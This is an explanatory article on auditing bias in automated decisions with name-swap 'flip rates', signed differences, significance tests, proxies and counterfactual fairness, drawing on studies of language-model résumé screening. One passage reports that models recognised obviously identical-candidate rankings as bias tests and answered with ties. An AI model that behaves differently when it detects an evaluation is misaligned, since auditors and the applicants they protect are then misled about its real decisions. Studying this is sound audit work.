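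Arbitrary flips can affect some groups more than others. On German Credit, Dai and colleagues found that alternative models that lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy flipped the decisions of 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men on average. Within the same limit, they also built a model that approved women and men at equal rates. It changed the decisions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, partly because the data included fewer women, so each change to a woman's decision did more to close the gap in approval rates. On the income data, the advantaged group had more borderline cases and so was more exposed to arbitrary flips.

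A flip rate describes the specific model that the auditor tested. Both versions of an edited pair go through the same classifier, so retraining can't cause a flip within the pair. But if the developer retrains the classifier, the edit may flip the predictions for different people, and the overall rate may change even if accuracy doesn't, so a rate from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

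An auditor with access to the training process can measure how much this matters by training several versions of the model and testing each one, and a handful may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models gave surprisingly good estimates of how many predictions conflict, provided the models differed in both their training data and their settings. In one comparison, a small set came close to the result from about two million models. Developers can also use the extra models to make decisions less arbitrary. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, groups of as few as five models that could decline to answer greatly reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

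The provider of a hosted language model may replace it without telling auditors. If an auditor runs all the original files one week and all the edited files the next, an update in between could change decisions, and every change would look like an effect of the edit. Running the original and edited versions of each file close together, in random order, prevents this.

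## Direction and size of the changes

A flip rate counts every changed decision the same way, whichever group the change favours. If a model accepts a résumé under the name James Smith and rejects the same résumé under the name Jamal Washington, that counts as one flip, and so does accepting Jamal and rejecting James. The rate also doesn't measure how far a score moved. With a cut-off of 60, an edit that lowers one applicant's score from 61 to 59 causes a flip, but an edit that lowers another's from 95 to 65 doesn't. To find out whether a model favours a group, and by how much, an auditor has to look at both the direction and the size of the changes.

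### Flips for and against a group

Take N edited pairs. Let b be the number that flip against a group, meaning that the group's version gets the worse decision, and let c be the number that flip in its favour. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / N

signed difference = (b − c) / N.

The signed difference is never larger in size than the flip rate, because subtracting c from b can't give a larger number than adding them. The two are equal in size only when every flip goes the same way. The signed difference also equals the gap between the approval rates of the two sets of versions, since a pair with identical decisions adds the same amount to both rates.

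In the ten loan applications, two flips went against women (applicants 4 and 8) and one went in their favour (applicant 3), so the signed difference is 10%.

Now suppose an auditor tests two models on 1,000 pairs each:

| Model | Flips against the group | Flips in its favour | Flip rate | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 12% | 0% |
| B | 55 | 5 | 6% | 5% |

Model A has twice the flip rate of model B but no net effect on the group, while model B reduces the group's approvals by 50 per 1,000 applications. An employer that picked the model with the lower flip rate would pick the one that disadvantages the group. Model A is still flawed, because 120 decisions depended on a name, but the people it harms are spread evenly across both groups.

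Some audits, including one of emergency triage, report the ratio of b to c instead. For model B, the ratio is 11 to 1. The ratio shows how lopsided the flips are but not how common they are, so audits should report the flip rate with it.

Random answers also affect the signed difference much less. Suppose a model approves the group's version of a file with probability p and the other version with probability q. If the runs are independent, the expected share of flips against the group is q(1 − p) and the expected share in its favour is p(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives q − p, so the instability floor cancels. For example, if an edit lowers approval from 50% to 40%, the expected flip rate is 50%, the same as if the edit had no effect. But 1,000 pairs would produce about 300 flips against the group and 200 in its favour.

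### The McNemar test

Even a model with no preference will rarely produce exactly as many flips one way as the other. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one the auditor found, if each discordant pair were as likely to go one way as the other. With n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c,

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. When b and c are equal, p is 1.

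For model B, with 55 flips in one direction and 5 in the other, p is about 1 in 100 billion, while for model A it is 1. The loan example has only three flips, and even if all three had gone against women, p would have been 2/8, or 25%. Six flips, all in the same direction, are the fewest that can bring p below the usual 5% threshold.

The formula for p doesn't include the number of pairs, N. A split of 55 to 5 gives the same p whether the auditor ran a thousand pairs, for a signed difference of 5%, or a million, for a signed difference of 0.005%. A very small p is therefore good evidence that flips are more common in one direction, but not that the signed difference is large.

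The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If an auditor runs one résumé under 20 pairs of names, an oddity in that résumé can produce 20 flips that the formula counts as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

### When opposite effects cancel

The signed difference can be zero even when a model has two opposite biases. Suppose half of model A's pairs are applications for engineering jobs and half are for nursing jobs. In engineering, 50 pairs flip against women and 10 in their favour. In nursing, 10 flip against women and 50 in their favour. The total is still 60 in each direction, but within each occupation p is less than one in a million.

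Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and models then screened them. The average gap was near zero, but women did worse than men in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. The Spanish science news service SMC España, in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), reports that biases built up from the writing of a CV to its screening and also affected recommended salaries. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender from the remaining text 81% of the time. Swapping the names on these finished résumés, as an auditor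 might, would leave those differences in the text unchanged.

Averages can also hide disparities in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. It compared selection rates across races without editing any names. Earlier work that pooled a vendor's data had found little disparity. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where Black applicants were at a legally significant disadvantage.

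Splitting the data into subgroups can produce false positives. If an auditor tests 20 occupations and none has a real effect, about one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Choosing the subgroups in advance and correcting for the number of tests removes most of this risk.

### How far the scores move

If a model gives scores, the auditor can measure the size of the effect directly. Write s and s′ for the scores of the two versions of a pair. Then

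mean absolute score difference = (1/N) × the sum of |s − s′| over all pairs.

For the ten loan applications, the average absolute change is 3.3 points. If we subtract the woman's version of each application from the man's and keep the signs, the average falls to 1.5 points in men's favour because some of the changes cancel out. As with flips, the signed average can never be larger than the absolute one.

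How many decisions a score shift flips depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. Suppose an edit lowers every applicant's score by exactly two points, scores are whole numbers, and the cut-off is 60. Only people who started at 60 or 61 lose their loans. Three banks use this model, each with 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants' scores | Number at 60 or 61 | Mean absolute score difference | Flip rate |
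|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 40 to 89 | 40 | 2 points | 4% |
| Spread evenly from 50 to 69 | 100 | 2 points | 10% |
| Half from 30 to 39, half from 80 to 89 | 0 | 2 points | 0% |

Changing the name has the same effect on the model's scores at all three banks. For a small shift in one direction, the flip rate is roughly the size of the shift multiplied by the share of applicants per point near the cut-off. At the bank with scores from 50 to 69, that is 2 points × 5% per point, or 10%.

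A difference between two flip rates may come from the applicants rather than the models. A flip rate of zero doesn't mean that the edit had no effect. If the bank with no flips later uses the scores to set interest rates, its customers will pay more because of the two-point shift. But a shift that never reaches a cut-off may do no harm if the bank uses the score only to approve or refuse. Whether the flip rate or the size of the shift matters more depends on how the bank uses the score.

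### An audit of individual decisions

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) measured flips, their direction and the score shifts for the same decisions. To imitate software that has learned from biased records, Barach trained a classifier on each of two public datasets, with the protected attributes among the inputs. On Adult, an income dataset, the favourable decision was a prediction that the person earned more than $50,000. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it was a prediction of low risk.

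The software then set each person's protected attributes to those of an advantaged group, all at once, and left everything else alone. On Adult this meant sex, race and whether the person was at least 40, and on COMPAS it meant race. For each person,

score shift = score as filed − score with the advantaged group's attributes.

A negative shift means the person's own attributes lowered the score. Barach calls a decision "harmed" if the classifier refused the application as filed but would have approved the edited version.

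| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Decisions that flipped | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Decisions that were harmed | 0.90% | 2.65% |

Adult's flip rate is about three times that of COMPAS, but its share of harmed decisions is about a third as large. Only one in nine Adult flips harmed the person by denying them a favourable decision. The others, about 7.1% of everyone tested, were people whom the classifier approved with their recorded attributes but would have refused with the supposedly advantaged ones.

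Men's scores were on average 7.49 points higher as filed than after the edit, which gives everyone the advantaged attributes. Sex can't explain this difference because the edit leaves it unchanged for men, and a White man under 40 keeps all his attributes, so his score can't shift. Age is probably the main reason. Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, as US age discrimination law does, but they tend to earn more than younger people, and the classifier predicts income. Changing several attributes in one edit makes such effects hard to separate.

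On COMPAS, nearly all the flips had to go in the same direction, because only race changed and the classifier gives race a single weight. The small gap between 2.7% and 2.65% is presumably due to rounding. Predictions for white defendants couldn't flip, because the edit didn't change their race. About 60% of the defendants were Black, so the flip rate among Black defendants was about 4.4%.

Barach also tested what best identifies the decisions that flipped, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On Adult, membership in a disadvantaged group gave an AUC of 0.672, closeness to the cut-off gave 0.883, and the size of the score shift gave 0.963. Closeness does well because decisions far from the cut-off hardly ever flip. But being close to the cut-off is not a sign of bias, since a model that ignored sex and race entirely would also put some people there. The 0.963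 is less impressive than it looks because the score shift and the flip are both calculated from the same two scores.

The score shifts could still help an employer decide which cases to review. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmed people, while reviewing members of disadvantaged groups found 6%. One harmed person was rejected with a score of 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with different protected attributes. These results don't show how often real hiring software flips decisions, because neither dataset records hiring decisions and Barach built both classifiers to use protected attributes.

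### Yes-or-no answers on 6,007 job postings

The largest name-swapping audit here reports b and c for every model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took 6,007 entry-level US job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Dropping incomplete records left 24,024 pairs. The researchers gave fourteen language models one applicant at a time and collected a "yes" or "no" decision on a phone interview.

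These are six of the fourteen, with flip rates worked out from the published counts. A positive signed difference means that the flips went against Black applicants on balance:

| Model | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Flip rate | Signed difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |
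| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-5.1 have almost the same flip rate but lean in opposite directions. GPT-oss-120b flips five times as often as Gemma 4 31B, but only Gemma has a statistically significant gap. GPT-oss-120b's flips split 1,382 to 1,421, and if the model had no racial preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

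I would not call GPT-oss-120b the fairer of the two on that evidence, though.

The model accepted about 13% of applicants, so about 45% of those it accepted under one name would have been rejected under the other. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as fixed, so their counts can't separate the effect of race from leftover randomness or from reactions to particular names. The changes could plausibly also reflect a general oversensitivity to edits. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that retrieve résumés for a job could react as strongly to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender.

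Frequent flips also make a small preference harder to detect. When b and c are close, the standard error of the signed difference is about √(b + c) / N. That is 0.10 points for Gemma 4 31B and 0.22 for GPT-oss-120b, so a true gap of 0.4 points would be easy to detect in Gemma's results but could easily be missed in GPT-oss-120b's.

Each posting supplied four pairs, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the intervals by resampling whole postings. This didn't change any of the main results. After they corrected for 14 tests, two of the weaker gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer statistically significant.

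GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White applicants. All the later models either favoured Black applicants or showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. One model is weak evidence of how models in general behaved in 2023.

### Ratings and forced choices

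Gaebler and colleagues compared the average ratings that eight models gave to 801 teaching applications, each in eight versions covering every combination of four races and two genders. Women generally got moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally got higher ratings than White ones. The pattern on GPT-3.5 persisted through several changes, including rewording the instructions, removing the interview transcripts, and replacing the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Differences in average ratings can reveal a preference too small to change many decisions, but they don't show how many applicants would gain or lose a job offer.

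Other audits ask the model to choose between two candidates. In Rozado (2026), *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 22 models each read a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women.

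This percentage can be turned into a signed difference. If the woman wins both times, the name decided the outcome in her favour, and if the man wins both times, it decided in his. Otherwise each wins once. So

share of choices won by women = 50% + half of (pairs where the woman wins twice − pairs where the man wins twice).

A share of 56.9% therefore means a signed difference of 13.8 points in women's favour, more than twice the largest gender gap that Gao and colleagues found. The flip rate must be at least 13.8%, and it could be much higher.

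When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's gap was significant after correction. A forced choice probably produces a larger gap because, when two CVs are similar, nearly every case is close to the cut-off and a slight preference can decide it. For example, if 14% of pairs are ties, a model that always breaks ties in favour of women but otherwise has no preference will choose women 57% of the time.

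Asking a model to choose between two candidates will reveal small preferences that ratings miss, but it will exaggerate their importance for an employer who rates applicants separately. It is more realistic when an employer is choosing between two finalists. The order of the candidates also affects the choice. The models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, a stronger effect than gender, so an auditor who usually listed the women first would find a large bias in their favour caused by order rather than gender.

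*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, extended the test to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. The models chose women 56.4% of the time for favourable outcomes, such as promotions and loans, and 48.7% of the time for unfavourable ones, such as layoffs and evictions. Being chosen for an unfavourable outcome is bad, so a rate below 50% also slightly favours women. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

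#### Allowing ties

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models pairs of equally qualified résumés with different signs of race and gender. They compared the models' choices when forced to pick one résumé with their choices when allowed to decline. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. Women and Black candidates kept an advantage when the models could decline. For a German-speaking sales job, the gaps shrank or reversed.

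In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question can reverse the direction of bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to assess the same hiring, lending and medical profiles in three formats: a rating, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092), while the other two formats showed no clear gap.

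The rankings used candidates of different quality to disguise the test's purpose. When all four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, or except for a hobby, the models returned a tie every time. When asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A tie in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

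A finding of no bias is more convincing if the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to one set of rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis reliably recovered disparities of a quarter of a ranking position or more, but not the smallest ones. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit posted in July, instead confirmed that three models responded to real differences in candidates' quality, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser instructions and talk of "culture fit". The effects of race and gender stayed very small. The quality check shows that the models used the content of the résumés, but recovering an artificial disparity is better evidence that an audit could have detected a small racial preference.

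### Why the audits point in different directions

Changes in training explain part of the disagreement. After training a language model on a huge body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's attributes outright. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities. In ten comparisons of a model before and after post-training, the advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold and the penalty for disability about two and a half times.

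Before post-training, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and a model that answers almost at random can't show much preference for anyone. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew only somewhat more, by around 400%, and the disability penalty grew less.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained. It favoured White applicants and men in the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, but favoured minority applicants and women when Gaebler and colleagues asked for ratings. The two audits used different jobs, different application materials and possibly different versions of the model, so these results don't show which difference mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91% of applicants in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so the gap there reflects which of the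 weaker applicants it rejected.

The strength of the cue also affects the size of the change. In Rozado's January experiments, removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced women's share of favourable choices from 56.4% to 54.1%. Wang and colleagues stated every attribute, which may partly explain why they found clear effects where name-only audits found small ones.

Sometimes the direction of a change comes from a mistake in the study's design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. But their schedule had paired those names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

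## Why a low flip rate does not establish fairness

Suppose two banks each receive 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The first bank's model approves everyone. The second bank's model never receives the applicant's group. It approves everyone who lives in one postcode, where 90% of the group A applicants and 30% of the group B applicants live, and refuses everyone else. If an auditor changes only the group on each application, no decision flips at either bank. But the first bank approves both groups at the same rate, while the second approves 90% of group A and 30% of group B.

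The third bank approves members of group A whose application number is even and members of group B whose number is odd. Changing an applicant's group always flips the decision, yet half of each group gets a loan. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) gives a similar example in which short people succeed if they are charming and tall people succeed if they are not.

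To compare other measures of fairness, suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people in the postcode and 20% of those outside it would repay a loan. Then 74 members of group A and 38 members of group B would repay. The table adds an imaginary fourth bank that knows in advance who will repay. Each cell after the flip rate gives the percentage for group A, then group B.

| Who gets a loan | Flip rate | Approved, of everyone | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would not | Would repay, of those approved |
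|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0% | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 74, 38 |
| People in one postcode | 0% | 90, 30 | 97, 63 | 69, 10 | 80, 80 |
| Even numbers in A, odd in B | 100% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 74, 38 |
| Exactly those who would repay | 0% | 74, 38 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

Demographic parity requires the two numbers under "of everyone" to match. Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require a match in each of the next two columns. Calibration requires a match in the last column and also among the people refused. Three of the banks have a flip rate of zero, and each passes a different set of these tests. The flip rate and these three tests measure separate properties, so an auditor who has measured one still has to measure the others.

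No bank in the table passes every test, and none could, because the two groups repay at different rates, 74% and 38%. If both groups had the same approval rate, and people who received the same decision repaid at the same rate in both groups, the two groups' overall repayment rates would have to be equal. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites more general proofs that the usual group measures conflict except in unusual cases.

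### Proxies in real data

At the second bank, postcode is a proxy for the protected attribute. Editing that attribute cannot reveal the proxy because it leaves the postcode unchanged. Matching people across groups, as Black and colleagues do, would expose the gap.

Barach's audit contains the same problem in real data. Changing race flipped only 2.7% of the COMPAS classifier's decisions, but Black defendants got the favourable prediction at 0.645 times the rate of white defendants. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Barach then replaced every flipped decision with the one the classifier made after the edit. The corrected decisions don't depend on recorded race, so repeating the edit would flip nothing, yet the ratio rose only to 0.703. On the Adult income data, the same correction raised women's rate of favourable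 decisions from 0.078 to 0.449 times men's. Barach attributes the rest of the gap to features such as education and working hours, which are correlated with sex.

It is less clear how much of the remaining gap is the classifier's fault. In the Adult data, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men earned more than $50,000, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have a ratio of about 0.36, lower than the corrected one. For COMPAS the perfectly accurate ratio would be about 0.78, so there the corrected classifier produced a wider gap than the records did. (The records may be biased too, since they count only the offences that came to the attention of the police.)

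Résumés contain many possible proxies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. Language models could identify the intended ethnicity with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores from 0.911 to 0.980 (F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1). Ethnicity was identifiable mostly from the languages, and without them Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. The added details also affected which résumés did well, and those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men had an advantage.

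An audit that swapped only names could have missed all of this. But the scores are probably higher than they would be for real applicants, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applies a related test to German résumés written by language models. It removes names and gendered wording, then trains simple classifiers to recover gender and ethnicity from the remaining text.

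In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding a single line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés was enough to produce racial bias in the models' decisions. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Borah and colleagues similarly warn that, despite their own low flip rates, a model may use the attribute indirectly through correlations.

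### Finding and removing proxies

US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a protected attribute is used to make decisions, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results. A low flip rate is mainly evidence about disparate treatment. But lawyers can argue that using a close proxy is also disparate treatment. Lenders therefore review their models' inputs for proxies too, often using rough correlations and lists of acceptable and unacceptable variables.

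Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a more systematic test. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, divides each feature's values into regions, calculates what share of the people in each region belong to the group, and takes the largest share. The feature is a proxy if that share reaches

T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants, and k is how many times more common the region has to be among members of the group than among everyone else. The auditor chooses k.

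In the postcode example, group B makes up half of all applicants but 87.5% of those who live outside the postcode (70 of 80). With k = 5 the threshold is 83%, so the test flags the postcode as a proxy for group B. Group A's largest share is 75% of the applicants inside it (90 of 120), so a test for group A alone would not have flagged the postcode.

The formula adjusts for group size. Under a fixed threshold of 95%, a region would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group made up half the population, but about 614 times as common if it made up 3%, so small groups would hardly ever reach the threshold. Sharma uses the largest share rather than an average because a model can use a single revealing value even if the feature reveals little about most people.

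Lenders usually delete a feature that fails such a test, which makes the model less accurate. Sharma instead adjusts the feature's values until they reveal less about the group. For example, a long credit history shows that a borrower is not young, so a lender could cap the recorded length and keep the rest of the information. The main weakness is that the test examines one feature at a time. Occupation, working hours and education may each reveal little about a person's sex but a lot together, and neither the test nor the adjustment is designed to handle such combinations.

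Features are harder to separate in a language model, so Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and called the difference between the two averages a "race direction". When the model read a new résumé, they moved the model's activations to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for gender. After these edits, gaps in interview rates were usually below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5 points.

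The edit also reduced the bias caused by the college line. Because the race direction came from separate texts, this is the best evidence that the models were reacting to race and not to the colleges' prestige. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't make this kind of edit.

### The 2023 measure called Counterfactual Flips

Some researchers start from the decision instead. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, wanted to find bias in models that never receive the protected attribute. Their example is Anna, a researcher whom a bank refuses a loan. The method works as follows:

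1. Train a second classifier to guess applicants' sex from the same features that the bank's model uses.
2. Generate changed versions of Anna's file that the bank would approve, for instance with a higher income and a longer employment contract. Cornacchia and colleagues made 100 for each refused person.
3. Run the second classifier on each changed version. Anna's Counterfactual Flips score is the share of versions that it classifies as male.
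4. Average the scores of the refused women and of the refused men, and compare the two averages. A large gap suggests bias.

Despite its name, this measure is not a flip rate, because the auditor changes the decision and counts how often the inferred attribute changes, instead of the other way round. The two measures can give opposite results for the same model. At the bank that lends by postcode, a refused member of group B could get a loan only by moving into the approved postcode, and a classifier using only the postcode would then predict group A. Group B would score 100%, although the flip rate is zero.

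Cornacchia and colleagues tested ten small classifiers, including three designed to reduce bias, on datasets that included Adult, drawn from the 1994 US census. The results are now mainly of historical interest. In one version of Adult, they removed sex, age, race, marital status and every feature strongly correlated with any of them, leaving only education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. A separate classifier could still infer sex from these six features with an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.94 on the fuller data. The gap between women's and men's scores ranged from 18 points for a support-vector machine to 92 points for a neural network.

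These gaps are hard to interpret, partly because they depend on the software that generates the changed files. For logistic regression, the gap was 40 points when the software generated new profiles and 8 points when it picked real people from the dataset. The measure also disagreed with a more familiar one, the difference in how often a model correctly identifies high-earning men and women. The neural network with the 92-point gap had the smallest such difference of all ten models, at 1.7 points. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), points out that the score also ignores how far each changed file is from the original, and adds a version that gives more weight to closer files.

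A more basic problem is that even a perfectly accurate model could have a large gap between women's and men's flip rates. About 85% of the people in the Adult dataset who earned more than $50,000 were men. If the software picked changed versions at random from those people, about 85% of the versions for women and 15% of those for men would change sex, a gap of 70 points. Ordinary classifiers have a gap of about that size on the fuller data. The measure can usefully show that the people a model approves resemble one group, but not whether that pattern comes from the model or from existing differences in income.

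### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness would in principle deal with the postcode problem, because a causal counterfactual also changes the postcode if the attribute influences where people live. But unlike approval rates, which anyone with the data can compare, causal counterfactuals cannot be observed. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and equal approval rates across groups are "basically equivalent" across a whole population. They offer a proof in each direction, under different assumptions.

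#### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Under a counterfactually fair model, a group's approval rate depends only on its members' background variables, which the attribute doesn't influence. If these variables have the same distribution in every group, the approval rates are equal.

Silva, who helped define counterfactual fairness in 2017, accepts this argument for the simplest causal diagrams but not in general (*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, 2024). A counterfactually fair model may also use things that influence the attribute. For example, the country where someone's parents were born may influence their religion, but their religion can't change where their parents were born. A lender that used only the parents' birthplace would be counterfactually fair with respect to religion, and its approval rates could still differ greatly between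 religions.

Kusner and colleagues gave conditions for parity in their original paper. The main one is that the background variables can be worked out exactly from the person's file. If so, the causal equations imply equal rates across groups, and unequal rates in the data would prove the equations wrong. Using the law school data, Rosenblatt and Witter tested a model that used only the part of each student's results that race and sex didn't explain. Its predictions clearly differed between groups, which is a reason to doubt the causal equations. Silva makes a similar point about misspecified models.

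The argument can still rule out counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley case if nothing influences both sex and the other variables. Berkeley accepted a larger share of men than of women overall, so on that assumption its admissions were not counterfactually fair. An auditor who changed only the sex on each application might still have found hardly any flips, since the gap disappeared within departments.

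#### From parity to counterfactual fairness

To go from equal approval rates to counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any model with equal approval rates and treat its output as a background variable. They define a new model that repeats this variable. The new model is counterfactually fair because changing the attribute can't affect its output.

The third bank shows the problem with using this proof in an audit. The proof applies because the bank's approval rates are equal, but it assumes that each applicant would get the same decision in either group. At this bank, changing an applicant's group always reverses the decision.

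Silva objects that a background variable has to represent something in the world, and researchers can't create one by definition. His counterexample uses an unnamed feature, which we can take to be a test score, that follows a normal distribution in each group. The model ranks each person by how many standard deviations their score is above or below their own group's average. The rankings have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires each person to keep the same ranking in the other group. Whether they would depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person gets in their own group and the score they would have got in the other. If ρ is 1, everyone keeps their place. If it is 0.5, people two standard deviations above their own group's average would, on average, be only one above the other group's. Researchers can't learn ρ from any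 dataset, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter say that they are free to choose the causal model, and they cite an earlier proof that parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness when someone else has fixed that model. So the disagreement is largely about whether an invented causal model should count. It shouldn't count in an audit, because the auditor wants to know how real people would have fared. Equal approval rates are therefore not evidence that a model is counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't guarantee good decisions. As Silva notes, a model that tosses a coin is counterfactually fair, although it would have a flip rate of 50%.

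#### When other group measures match

Anthis and Veitch show that parity is only one of the group measures that can coincide with counterfactual fairness. Which one does depends on how the bias got into the data:

| Source of the bias | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Race affects whether a crime leads to a prosecution, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
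| The outcome affects who is in the data | Illness and wealth both affect who has a laboratory test | Equal error rates |
| The model's inputs affect who is in the data | Finances and group both affect who applies to a bank | Calibration |

These results assume that no causal effects cancel out exactly, that nothing else in the causal model influences the protected attribute, and that the attribute and the outcome are linked only through the bias. Anthis and Veitch simulated each kind of bias in the Adult data and trained a counterfactually fair model for each. Every model satisfied its matching measure to within half a percentage point, but the model for data with errors in the recorded outcome had a calibration gap of 82 points. An auditor who doesn't know how the data came to be biased can't tell which of these measures to use as a substitute for counterfactual fairness.

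### What a low rate does show

The flip rate does put an upper bound on the tested cue's direct effect on decisions. The signed difference can't exceed the flip rate, so if 2% of pairs flip, changing the cue can't have altered the approval rate for those cases by more than two percentage points. This holds even if the model's answers are partly random. A flip rate that is high but no higher than the instability floor is much less reassuring, because a real effect can be hard to distinguish from random flips. How well the result generalizes to similar cases depends on the number of pairs. Zero flips in 300 independent pairs is good evidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

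A low flip rate shows only that the cue the auditor changed had little effect. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses names to signal race and gender in hiring, lending and medical cases, and describes any difference as a response to everything a name conveys, including social class. A model with a low flip rate on such a test might still react to a dialect, a college or an explicit statement of race. The paper reports the gap in favourable decisions between groups separately from the flip rate.

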